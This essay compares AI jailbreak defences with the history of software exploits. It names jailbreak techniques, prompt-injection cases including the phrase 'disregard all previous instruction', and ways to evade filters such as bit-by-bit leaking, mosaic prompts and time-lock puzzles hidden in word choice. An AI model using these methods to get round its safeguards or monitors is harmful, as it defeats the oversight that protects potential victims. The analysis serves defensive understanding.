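# What the history of computer security predicts for defences against AI jailbreaks

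## Jailbreaks, software exploits and the argument from precedent

Companies that offer AI models to the public use safeguards to try to stop the models from helping with certain harmful tasks, such as writing ransomware or designing a biological weapon. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards. Users have been finding jailbreaks since 2022, and they keep finding new ones as developers close those they learn about.

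Computer security has a much longer history of the same kind. For decades, attackers have found flaws in operating systems, web browsers and other programs, developers have fixed them, and attackers have moved on to the next flaw. Nobody made ordinary software fully secure, but people kept using it to bank and run hospitals. The question is whether that history predicts how AI safeguards will fare. Answering it requires vocabulary from both fields and an account of what it means to forecast from precedent.

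### How developers guard a deployed model

A large language model first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, and it picks up dangerous knowledge along with everything else. The newest models also have dangerous skills. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model, if it has suitable tools and access, can discover new security flaws in a wide range of strongly defended systems and work out how to attack them, and that it does not need step-by-step human direction to do so.

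In refusal training, developers further train the model itself on examples of requests that break their rules, each paired with the response they want. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that a model can act on many more inputs than such training can cover. The examples may not include requests in another language or in base64 (a standard way of writing computer data as plain characters), and the model may then answer them. In the system card for GPT-5, the safety document that accompanied the model, OpenAI reported that training focused on refusal is brittle when a prompt hides its purpose and poorly suited to fields like biology, where a general answer may be safe when a detailed one is not. OpenAI moved to what it calls safe-completions, which put more weight on whether the answer is safe and less on whether the request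 looks bad.

Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that read a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and block what looks dangerous. They sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes miss dangerous ones, and moving the threshold for blocking reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set the threshold for Claude Fable 5. The company had the classifiers block many requests that were probably harmless and let through only those that looked very clearly safe. It calls this zone of blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin. The margin inconveniences legitimate users. For example, a programmer with an ordinary debugging question may get an answer from an older, weaker model instead.

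Monitoring covers longer stretches of use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single moment would reveal. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its November 2026 model. A company that catches a user breaking its rules can warn the user or suspend or ban the account. Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. Its January edition of the same data reported 1.45 million for the previous half-year, with 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. These totals cover every breach of the company's terms, including its rules on which countries it serves, so they do not show how many users were banned for jailbreaking.

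Access rules determine who gets a version of a model with fewer safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released it in June 2026 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Security professionals and life scientists can now apply to verification programs for adjusted safeguards on the newer models.

Developers stack these measures because they expect each one to fail some of the time, a strategy that security engineers call defence in depth. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, a primer from the US policy group ARI, shows that if each of five layers stops 90% of attacks and the layers fail independently, only one attack in 100,000 (0.1⁵) gets through. Independence is an optimistic assumption. If a disguise that fools one layer always fools the other four, five layers let through one attack in ten,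 the same as a single layer. In either case, the layers can raise the attack cost, meaning the money, time and skill needed to obtain a working attack.

### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

Many jailbreaks are surprisingly simple. ARI's examples include asking the model to play a character who has no rules, and filling the prompt with many invented exchanges in which a model complies with harmful requests, so that complying again fits the pattern. Another trick is to get the model to begin its reply with a word like "yes". The model chooses each word based on the words before it, so a reply that starts by agreeing is much more likely to continue that way.

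Jailbreaks differ in how much they unblock. Anthropic's post on Fable 5 distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unblock only requests within the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unblock some specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most prohibited requests in a domain, such as cyberattack or biological weapons. Developers fear universal jailbreaks most because causing harm usually takes several steps, and a narrow jailbreak may help an attacker with only one of them.

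Testers decide for themselves how much counts as "most". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a universal jailbreak as one that can "very broadly" bypass the safeguards and unblock a wide range of cyber capabilities, but it gives no number. One tester might require success on nine requests in ten and another on half, so they could disagree about whether the same technique is universal. A report that nobody has found a universal jailbreak therefore means little without the threshold. Some researchers also use "universal" for an attack that works across many different models, which is a separate property.

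People can even disagree about whether something is a jailbreak at all. Shortly after Fable 5 came out, an AI hacker claimed to have broken it with prompts alone, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that the company denied this was a real jailbreak. In another case that month, researchers gave the model code with known or planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code", and with some manual work they turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic classed this as minor. The security expert Katie Moussouris, whose comments the software developer Simon Willison collected on his blog, said it was not a bypass of any kind, because defenders need a model to find and fix bugs. The US government took it seriously enough to put the model under export controls for more than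 two weeks. In cybersecurity the same output can serve attack or defence, so what counts as a jailbreak depends partly on what the developer has chosen to prohibit.

### Prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, and Willison (2024), who named prompt injection, wrote a post distinguishing them. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model's own safeguards. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that the model reads, to turn it against the person or application using it. Willison's definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, limit prompt injection to attacks on applications that join instructions from a trusted developer to text from an untrusted source, so that the model receives both as one string.

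In an early demonstration in 2024, Johann Rehberger tested a version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer on its user's behalf. He put up a web page with a line of text telling the computer to download a file called Support Tool and launch it. Willison describes this as about the simplest attack that could possibly work, and it did work. The victim was the user, who had asked for nothing harmful and whose machine the attacker could now control.

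The victim of a prompt injection can be someone other than the person typing. When people on X found that posting "disregard all previous instruction" could make automated accounts drop their scripts, the victim was whoever ran the account. Prompt injection always leaves somebody on the application's side who would want to know about the attack and stop it. But a person who jailbreaks a model to get help with a weapon has good reason to keep quiet, and the people the weapon might hurt are not part of the conversation.

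### Software flaws and exploits

The software half of the comparison relies heavily on one type of mistake. A program keeps the data it is working on in memory, a long row of numbered cells. Suppose it reserves eight cells, numbers 100 to 107, for a user's name, and cell 108 records whether the user is an administrator, with 0 meaning no and anything else meaning yes. The programmer expects short names and forgets to check their length. Someone enters twenty characters. The program copies them one after another into cells 100 to 119, and the last twelve overwrite unrelated data. Cell 108 now holds the ninth character of the "name" instead of 0, so the program treats the user as an administrator.

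This is a memory-safety bug, a programming error that lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in a primer that such a bug may only cause a crash or may let an attacker take over the system. Takeover is possible because modern computers keep a program's instructions in the same memory as its data, so input can end up running as code. The widely used languages C and C++ leave the length check to the programmer, while memory-safe languages such as Rust and Python largely prevent the error.

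A bug does no harm of this sort until somebody works out how to use it. An exploit is a working method that turns a software flaw into unauthorised access or control. In this example, the exploit is the twenty-character name. A patch is an update from the software's maker that repairs the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix, so called because defenders had zero days to prepare. Even a patch can help attackers for a while. Anthropic notes in its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards that it is sometimes possible to build an exploit by looking at the patch. Malware is software made to do harm, such as spyware, worms that spread by themselves, and ransomware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. It often gets in through an exploit, though persuading someone to open an attachment may work just as well.

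Both fields also need threat models, which describe the attackers a defence should withstand, what they want and what they can do. Calling a defence "secure" means little without one. A classifier may work well against people who use a company's website but not against someone using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, because that person can run the model without the classifier.

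### Forecasting from a reference class

Predicting the future of AI safeguards from the history of software uses a method that Kahneman and Tversky (1977) described in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department. They distinguished two kinds of evidence. Singular information concerns the case at hand, while distributional information concerns how a set of similar past cases, called the reference class, turned out. Later writers call reasoning from the details of the case the inside view, and starting from the record of the reference class the outside view.

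Daniel Kahneman's favourite illustration came from a team he worked with in 1976 on a school curriculum about judgement and decision making. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a LessWrong post, reprints the version he and Dan Lovallo published in 1993. After about a year of work, each team member wrote down how long they thought a complete draft would take, and the guesses ran from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert answered that about 40% had given up, that none of the others had finished in less than seven years, and that this team seemed slightly below average. It finished about eight years later. In a 2023 interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman stressed that the same person had held both views. The expert's written guess had been as optimistic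 as everyone else's, and the expert gave the statistics only when asked.

Kahneman and Tversky attributed the optimism to planners discounting mishaps that are individually unlikely. A building goes up on time only if there is no strike, late delivery, freak weather or other mishap. If twenty independent mishaps each have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is about 64%. The outside view avoids this error because the record of past projects already includes the mishaps that nobody thought of. Kahneman and Tversky recommended a forecast between the average for the class and the forecaster's impression of the case, and closer to the average the less predictable such cases are.

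They also allowed that some questions, such as when leukaemia will be cured, are close to unique and have little or no record to consult. But they warned that knowing a case in great detail makes it look more unusual than it is. The people who know the most about AI safeguards are well placed to see what is new about them, but are also likely to overestimate how much is new. Deciding which past cases belong in the class is itself a judgement, and in 2023 Kahneman advised trying more than one class and comparing the results.

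### The argument in steps

Writers including Williams-King and colleagues have compared AI safeguards with computer security, and they draw different lessons from the comparison. The argument discussed here is fairly hopeful and has five premises.

1. Jailbreak defence trails attack. People find new jailbreaks more easily than developers can close them off.
2. Software defence trailed attack too, and it never reached worst-case security, the property that no attack within a stated threat model succeeds.
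3. Software stayed usable all the same. People and businesses kept relying on it, at a cost they could bear.
4. Structural change later shifted the balance. For a long time defenders relied on mitigations, which leave flaws in place and make them harder to exploit. Then redesigns such as memory-safe languages made a whole class of flaw impossible or rare.
5. The two cases are alike in the respects that matter.

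The conclusion is that AI safeguards will follow a similar course, in which attackers keep breaking them, the models remain usable anyway, and a redesign eventually removes much of the problem.

The premises support different parts of the conclusion. The first two and the fifth together give reason to expect jailbreaks to continue, even if the other two are false. The expectation that society can live with jailbreaks rests on the third premise, and the hope of a lasting improvement rests on the fourth. Both also depend on the fifth, because the history of software is evidence about jailbreaks only if the two are alike in relevant ways. Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion is not certain, just as the curriculum expert's figures did not guarantee that the team would need seven years. Any of the premises could also be false or only partly true, and the following sections test each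 of them.

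## Worst-case security and the limits on reaching it

A system has worst-case security against a stated threat model if no input available to the attacker, however rare, causes the prohibited outcome. Average-case reliability is the share of inputs from a given source, such as last month's traffic or a test set, that the system handles correctly. A filter that catches 99.9% of the harmful requests in a test set is very reliable on that set, but an attacker can search for the other 0.1%, or for something the testers never thought of.

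A defence can perform well on random inputs and still fail on inputs designed to defeat it. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, simulated gatekeepers that decide whether a program may run. One simple gatekeeper runs the program for a fixed number of steps and approves it if it has done nothing forbidden by then. With a trial of 128 steps, it approved no unsafe programs among 2.2 million random ones. Pérez-Acle then generated programs that each work out what a particular gatekeeper will decide and do the opposite. Every gatekeeper that saved time by not running the program for its full allowance was wrong about the program written against it.

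### Many attempts against a good filter

Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. That chance reaches 50% after 693 attempts and 99% after about 4,600. If the developer cuts the filter's failure rate tenfold, so that it stops 99.99% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts falls to under 10%. But an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts again has a 63% chance. A better filter increases the number of attempts an attacker is likely to need, but a filter with any fixed failure rate above zero will eventually fail.

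Real attempts are not independent. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, sending one prompt 1,000 times is no better than sending it once. If the 1,000 attempts are ten ideas, each with a hundred trivial rewordings that all get the same result, the chance of success is only about 1%. But the same consistency helps attackers once they find a prompt that works, because it will work again for them and for anyone who copies it.

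Learning from failures helps attackers much more than repeated guessing does. Suppose a prompt has ten yes-or-no features and the filter passes only one of the 1,024 combinations. Blind guesses fail 99.9% of the time, and an attacker who works through the list needs about 512 tries on average. If each refusal reveals whether the last change brought the prompt closer to passing, the attacker can settle one feature at a time and needs at most eleven tries. A filter's failure rate on a fixed set of prompts is therefore a poor guide to how long it will withstand an attacker who adapts. Banning accounts limits both guessing and learning. If a developer bans each account after ten blocked attempts, the attacker needs a hundred accounts to make the original 1,000 attempts.

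People who attack software are in a similar position. Williams-King and colleagues point out that one flaw is often enough to compromise a system, and that average professional code contains about 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines.

### Cohen's proof that no virus detector is perfect

A defender might hope to get rid of the last 0.1% altogether. For one important kind of detector, that is impossible. Fred Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that can infect others, meaning that it inserts a copy of itself, possibly an altered one, into their code. Cohen had tried this out on a shared university computer, where a test virus gained full control in under an hour in each of five trials. The paper then proves that no program can tell viruses from other programs without error. The proof goes like this:

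1. Assume that a perfect detector exists, and call it D. Given any program, D always finishes and correctly answers whether the program is a virus.
2. Write a new program, C, which contains a copy of D and runs it on C's own code.
3. Write C so that if D answers "virus", C does nothing, and if D answers "not a virus", C infects another program.
4. If D answers "virus", C infects nothing and is not a virus, so D is wrong. If D answers "not a virus", C is a virus, so D is wrong again.
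5. D cannot be right about C, so the perfect detector in step 1 does not exist.

D's maker could add a rule that recognises C, but that would produce a new detector, and the same method would produce a new program that defeats it. Cohen concluded that a detector can be built for any particular virus, but that no detector can catch every virus. In the paper's example, a virus marks infected files with the line "1234567". A detector can look for that line, but the attacker can then change it to "123456".

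Detecting viruses by watching what programs do, instead of reading their code, has the same problem. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a runnable program, counts as a virus under Cohen's definition when it compiles a new version of itself. Only certain inputs make it do this, so the detector would have to judge the inputs by their appearance, and the same proof applies to them.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is a broader result of the same kind as Cohen's. It concerns properties of what a program does, rather than its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly in every case which ones have it. It is easy to check whether a program contains the word "delete", but no general method can determine whether it will ever delete anything. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that is forbidden to open a safe. The program searches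 the even numbers above two for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe only if it finds one. The safe stays closed if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unsettled when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

These theorems are about idealised computers with unlimited memory. A checker could answer any question about a real, finite machine by going through all the machine's states, but that helps very little. A machine with only 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ states, and a checker that went through a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. Pérez-Acle proves that, under standard assumptions about how computers simulate one another, any checker that is always right must take time of this order on at least one program.

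### Guarantees that the proof leaves open

Cohen proved that no detector can be right about every program, but his proof still allows a detector that errs only by rejecting safe programs. Such a checker accepts only the programs it can prove safe and rejects everything else, including many safe programs it cannot analyse. An attacker therefore cannot find a program that it accepts but that lacks the safety property it checks for.

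Some real systems reject any program they cannot verify. Linux lets users load small extension programs into its core, but its eBPF verifier rejects any that it cannot prove safe. With proof-carrying code, the program's author must supply the proof, and the receiving computer only checks it. Rust's type checker also rejects some harmless programs so that it can guarantee certain properties of the ones it accepts.

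A conservative checker is less useful because it also rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on miniature models of programs, with a crude rule that accepted a model only if the forbidden operation appeared nowhere in it. The rule accepted 72% of the safe models with three states but only 47% of those with five. Cohen had a similar worry in 1987. He expected cautious rules on sharing to make systems less and less usable, until users were back to working in isolation. The safety margin around Claude Fable 5 involves a similar trade-off, since Anthropic's classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless. But unlike a conservative checker, a trained classifier comes with no proof that what it lets through is safe.

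In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, the computer scientist David Evans (2017) summed up the general lesson as "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Defenders have to pick a problem they can solve.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known case of software with a worst-case guarantee is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can compromise everything that runs on it. A microkernel keeps that part as small as possible. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) gave a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification describes.

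They wrote one specification of what each operation should do, and a second, more detailed one of how it should do it. They proved that every step the C code can take matches a step the detailed specification allows, and that every step in the detailed specification matches one in the first. They assumed nothing about what the programs running on the kernel would do, so the proof covers malicious programs as well as buggy and honest ones. No such program can crash the kernel or subvert it with a malformed request or a buffer overflow, the kind of overlong input that made an ordinary user an administrator in the earlier example. The proof therefore provides worst-case security in the full sense, for one threat model and one piece of software.

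The guarantee depends on its assumptions, which in 2009 were that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the handling of processor caches were correct. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, counts 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C as verified and the other 1,200 as start-up code.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, with 11 spent on seL4 itself and 9 on languages, tools and libraries for proofs of this kind. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of C. The team expected a second kernel to take about 8 person-years for code and proof together, twice the standard estimate for an ordinary kernel of that size.

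Student projects and an adaptation to other hardware had turned up 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. The total, about 18 per thousand lines, is within the range that Williams-King and colleagues give for ordinary professional code. Unlike with ordinary code, the team could say after the proof that no defects remained, as long as the specification was right and the assumptions held.

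The assumptions have since become weaker. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reported a further proof about the machine code, so the team no longer had to trust the compiler. They had also proved that the kernel enforces its rules on which program may change what, and that users can configure it to stop programs from leaking information to one another. By then the proofs and specifications came to 480,000 lines. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, small defects appeared in every category of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. An attacker would do best to look there, or in the much larger programs that run on the kernel.

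Almost no software that people use every day is this small. Very careful work without a full proof can still leave few bugs. Williams-King and colleagues cite a critical 400,000-line NASA application on which the agency spent about $30 million a year to reach 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, or about four bugs in total. The labour figures for proofs are probably out of date, however. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, a 2026 paper, describes a system in which a language model suggests proof steps and conventional tools check and repair them. The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4, and its proofs, once they pass the checker, are as good as those written by people.

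Proofs would still need a specification even if they took less work to write. The abstract specification of seL4 is 4,900 lines of formal logic, and nobody has written anything like it for "gives meaningful help with a weapon". The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who ran into this difficulty when working on AI alignment, said in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) that human values "seem to be a moving target".

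### Limits on filtering what a model reads and writes

Even with an agreed definition of harm, a filter faces limits that resemble Cohen's. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied filters that judge what a model's text means rather than check it for listed words. If the text is a program, Rice's theorem implies that no filter can always judge correctly what it would do. For ordinary text of limited length, they proved a separate result that needs three assumptions. The first is that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes. The second is that the filter has access to the output but not to the user's choice of code. The third is that a coded version of a forbidden text is itself forbidden if the recipient can decode it.

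Any harmless-looking output, such as a soup recipe, stands for a forbidden text under some code, and the user may have asked for that code. The filter therefore has to block the recipe and, by the same reasoning, every other output. A filter that meets the third assumption must allow all outputs or none.

The proof is valid, but the third assumption is very demanding. A person who does not already have the forbidden text cannot choose the code that turns it into a soup recipe. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would have to use a general-purpose code. Text encoded this way usually looks like gibberish, which a cautious filter can block, though doing so also hinders people with a good reason to want encoded text. They also accept that the strict result fails for a filter that reads the prompt along with the output, since the prompt contains the instruction to encode.

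Two other attacks in the same paper are harder to dismiss. One works even if the filter allows only two outputs, say "yes" and "no". The user asks the model to compose the forbidden text privately and then reveal it one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 questions. The other, called a mosaic prompt, splits a harmful task into harmless parts. Someone who wants to spread a program that secretly records typing can ask in separate conversations for an email inviting the reader to download an attachment, a function that logs keystrokes to a file, and a function that emails a file to a server. Each of these has innocent uses. But the attacker needs to know how the parts fit together, so mosaic prompts help experts more than novices.

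In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) instead assumed that a filter does much less computation than the model it guards. This is usually true because a large filter would be slow and expensive. An attacker can then hide a request inside a problem that the model has time to solve but the filter does not.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers designed to keep a message locked until the recipient has done a set amount of computing. The sender multiplies two secret primes to get a number n, picks a starting number, and squares it t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. The final remainder is the key to the message. As far as anyone knows, people without the primes must do all t squarings one after another, so extra computers do not help. The sender can use the primes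 to skip most of this work. For example, with primes 7 and 11, n is 77, and ten squarings starting from 2 give the key 16. Someone who knows the primes can instead divide 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, take the remainder, 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a t chosen so that the model can finish the squarings but the filter cannot.

A puzzle written directly in the prompt would look like a long random number, and a filter could block it, so Ball and colleagues hid the puzzle in the prompt's choice of words. A language model uses random numbers to help pick each word. An attacker can replace those numbers with the puzzle's digits and have this model write an innocent-looking prompt. The target model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle and carries out the hidden request. The filter cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

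Their theorem holds that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can separate attack prompts from innocent ones. It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. The proof constructs a model with a special routine for recovering and opening puzzles, and the 2025 paper concedes that this model's behaviour may be contrived. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* by Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), argues in reply that a filter imposed from outside, for example by a regulator, has to work on every model. That is a good reply for regulators, but a weaker one for a developer who builds both the model and the filter and can leave the routine out. Quanta's headline,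 that AI protections "will always have holes", is therefore stronger than the theorem.

Still, capable models do decode messages when asked. In a small experiment by Ball and colleagues, a simple letter-shifting cipher raised the share of jailbreak prompts that got past one widely used filter from 34% to 88%.

Ball and colleagues' second theorem covers output filters, even those that do more computation than the model. It has less bearing on misuse. In the proof, an output is harmful because of a hidden message that takes far more time to uncover than either the model or the filter has. That may fairly describe a business plan with bad consequences that nobody foresees, but it does not fit a bomb recipe, which is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can read it. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

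### Which safeguards these results bind

All of these results concern whether a successful attack exists, not how long an attacker would take to find one or how much the search would cost. They apply most directly to a general-purpose model that anyone can use anonymously, behind a small filter that reads only text. Worst-case security is probably unachievable for that arrangement. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about one class of defences that process a prompt before it reaches the model, but warns against concluding that defence is futile.

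Ball and colleagues' filtering theorem does not apply if the filter uses about as much computation as the model or can read the model's internal activity. Neither condition guarantees that the filter will work. Glukhov and colleagues, who also left internal methods out of their analysis, doubted that anyone could easily show such a method to be reliable in every case.

Identity checks change the threat model. If only verified biologists can use a model's full biology skills, the filter no longer has to tell a biologist from an attacker by their words alone. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls and user monitoring for this reason. Monitoring also works better when each conversation belongs to a known person. The keystroke logger's three parts look more suspicious side by side, and 16,000 yes-or-no questions from one account are easy to notice. The remaining risks are that a verified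 user is malicious, that someone steals an account, or that the software enforcing the checks has a bug.

Developers can regain a guarantee by narrowing a system's scope. Glukhov and colleagues describe a system that accepts only inputs from an approved list and returns only approved outputs. The developer could in principle check every combination in advance, although there may be too many to check in practice. A bank's assistant that matches a customer's menu choices to one of 200 approved replies cannot write ransomware, whatever the customer tries, but it also cannot do most of what people want from a language model.

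## Attack and mitigation in software: memory bugs, browsers and malware

Ordinary operating systems and web browsers contain millions of lines of C, too many for a proof like seL4's, so their makers relied on mitigations. Every mitigation depends on an assumption about what attackers must do or cannot find out. Since the late 1980s, attackers have got around one such assumption after another.

### From the Morris worm to control-flow integrity

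When a program calls a function, a reusable block of code, it stores in memory the address where it should resume afterwards. This return address often sits close to the function's own data. If the data overflows, it can overwrite the return address and send the program somewhere else. The Morris worm, which a graduate student released in November 1988, used this method among others to spread across the early internet. *Corrupted Memories of Memory Corruption*, Bos's 2024 lecture on the history of these attacks, shows the vulnerable code. It was in a program that answered questions about a computer's users. The program reserved space for 512 characters for each request and never checked how many arrived.

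Crispin Cowan and colleagues published the first well-known defence, the stack canary, in 1998. The program puts a random value between a function's data and its return address, and stops if the value has changed when the function ends. This works if the attacker has to overwrite memory in one continuous run and does not know the value. But some bugs let an attacker write directly to a chosen location and skip the canary, and others reveal the canary, so the attacker can write the same value back. Programs also store other addresses that canaries do not protect.

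Another defence marks the memory that holds data as non-executable, so the processor won't run anything there as code. Its designers assumed that attackers needed to bring their own code. In 1997 a programmer known as Solar Designer, who had written a patch that did this for part of Linux's memory, publicly demonstrated that an attacker could get around it by redirecting the program to code already there, such as a standard library function. Hovav Shacham showed in 2007 that short fragments of a common library, run in the right order, can carry out any computation. Microsoft had built non-executable memory into Windows in 2004, seven years after Solar Designer's demonstration. The defence was still worth having because it added almost no overhead and blocked the easiest attacks.

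To reuse existing code, an attacker has to know where it is. Address randomisation, which the PaX project introduced for Linux in 2001, loads code and data at unpredictable positions. The 32-bit computers of the time often had only about 65,000 (2¹⁶) possible positions, and Shacham and colleagues showed in 2004 that an attacker could guess the right one on a web server in under four minutes on average. Newer 64-bit computers have far too many positions to guess, but a single bug that reveals one address can let an attacker work out the rest.

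*SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, a 2013 survey of attacks and defences by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, describes six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that defeated both non-executable memory and address randomisation by leaking addresses and reusing code. Five of them targeted programs, such as browsers, that run scripts supplied by whoever made the page or file. An attacker's script can read the leaked address and finish building the attack on the victim's machine.

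Control-flow integrity, which Martín Abadi and colleagues proposed in 2005, checks each jump to a stored address against a list of legitimate destinations. It assumed that the list would be short enough to leave attackers nothing useful, and that attackers need to divert the program. But it is hard to work out exactly which destinations are legitimate, and the first version let such a jump go to any function that the program ever called in this way. Attackers also don't always need to divert the program. In the earlier example of the overlong name, the attacker changes one cell that records who is an administrator, and the program then follows its normal course. Other researchers showed, also in 2005, that such data-only attacks were a realistic threat.

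### Why stronger defences went unused

By 2013 researchers knew how to stop all of these attacks. A system called SoftBound, together with an extension called CETS, records the limits of every piece of memory and whether it is still in use, and checks the record at each access. Its designers proved that it catches every memory-safety error, provided that it covers every part of the program. Almost nobody used it. Szekeres and colleagues compared the published figures for this and other defences:

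| Defence | Average slowdown | Widely used in 2013? | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | about 0% | Yes | Writes that skip the canary |
| Non-executable memory | 0% | Yes | Reuse of existing code |
| Address randomisation, partial | 0% | Yes | Leaked addresses |
| Address randomisation, full, on 32-bit machines | 10% | No | Leaked addresses |
| Control-flow integrity (Abadi) | 16% | No | Loose rules on where functions return |
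| SoftBound with CETS | 116% | No | None |

The slowdown figures come from the developers of each defence, who used different machines and test programs, so they are only rough estimates. Even so, defences that slowed programs by more than about 10% rarely came into wide use, and some people in the industry put the limit at 5%. Most Linux distributions randomised only the position of libraries, because also randomising the main program's position slowed it by 10% on older machines.

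Compatibility was an obstacle as well as speed. Write Integrity Testing slowed programs by about 10% and blocked most of the attacks in the survey, but it did not work properly with existing libraries. A protected program keeps extra records about its memory. If an unprotected library reserves memory without updating those records, the program may treat a legitimate access as an attack and crash. Companies will not ship a defence that crashes working programs. Other schemes required programmers to annotate old code by hand, or had to analyse a whole program at once, although modern programs load many parts separately.

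Software makers also had little commercial pressure to accept these costs. *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* (Watson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible market failure. A software maker pays for a stronger defence immediately, while the damage from weak software comes later and falls mostly on other people. Customers also have trouble telling which products are safer, so they cannot easily reward their makers.

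### Memory tagging and Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement

Building the checks into the processor makes them much faster, but in 2013 Szekeres and colleagues considered new hardware features unrealistic. In 2018, however, Apple began making phone chips that attach a short cryptographic signature to stored code addresses, so an attacker who changes an address also has to forge its signature. The first version leaked information about valid signatures through small differences in timing.

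In 2019 the chip designer Arm published a specification for memory tagging. Each block of memory gets a tag, and so does each reference the program uses to reach it. If the two tags differ, the processor blocks the access and the program can be stopped. Neighbouring blocks get different tags, which catches overflows. A block gets a new tag when the program reuses it, which catches use-after-free bugs, where a program keeps using memory it has already given up. A tag has only 16 possible values, so a random guess is right about one time in 16. The defence therefore relies on attackers being unable to learn the tags and on wrong guesses causing a crash.

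Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, a September 2025 post from its security engineers, explains why they considered the first specification too weak. In one mode, the processor reported a mismatch only after a delay, during which an attacker could act. The processor also did not check access to untagged memory. On Google's Pixel phones, outside researchers had found a way to learn the tags from timing, because the processor starts some work before it is known to be needed, and the discarded work leaves traces in timing.

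Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) keeps different types of data in separate areas of memory, checks memory tags immediately and at all times, and adds several protections to keep the tags secret. It comes with the iPhone 17 and covers the kernel and more than 70 other processes. Apple's own attack team, which worked on MIE from 2020 to 2025, took exploit chains from real spyware attacks and tried to rebuild them on a protected system. Such chains combine several flaws to take over a device. The team could not restore any of them, even by substituting new bugs. This is good evidence that MIE breaks existing methods, but Apple chose the tests and the testers. Apple also acknowledged that some bugs survive, including overflows that stay within a single block and so never reach memory with a different tag.

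Eight months later, in May 2026, the security company Calif announced the first public exploit of the macOS kernel on a Mac protected by MIE. A researcher had found the bugs on 25 April, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May, with help from Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. It was a data-only attack, like those researchers had warned about in 2005. The attacker had to be running a program on the Mac already, so a remote attacker would need at least one more flaw. According to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update*, researchers have since bypassed MIE on a phone too, and Apple responded with a software update.

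### The 70% figure

None of these mitigations removes bugs, and large software makers have kept finding them. In 2019 Matt Miller of Microsoft reported that about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year were memory-safety bugs, and that the share had barely changed since 2006. In 2020 Google's Chrome team found the same share among 912 serious flaws dating back to 2015. About half of those memory-safety bugs were use-after-free errors. Watson and colleagues report that memory-safety bugs made up about two thirds of critical flaws across the major operating systems and browsers for more than twenty years, and that the rate of such bugs stayed roughly constant despite heavy spending on code review and automated testing.

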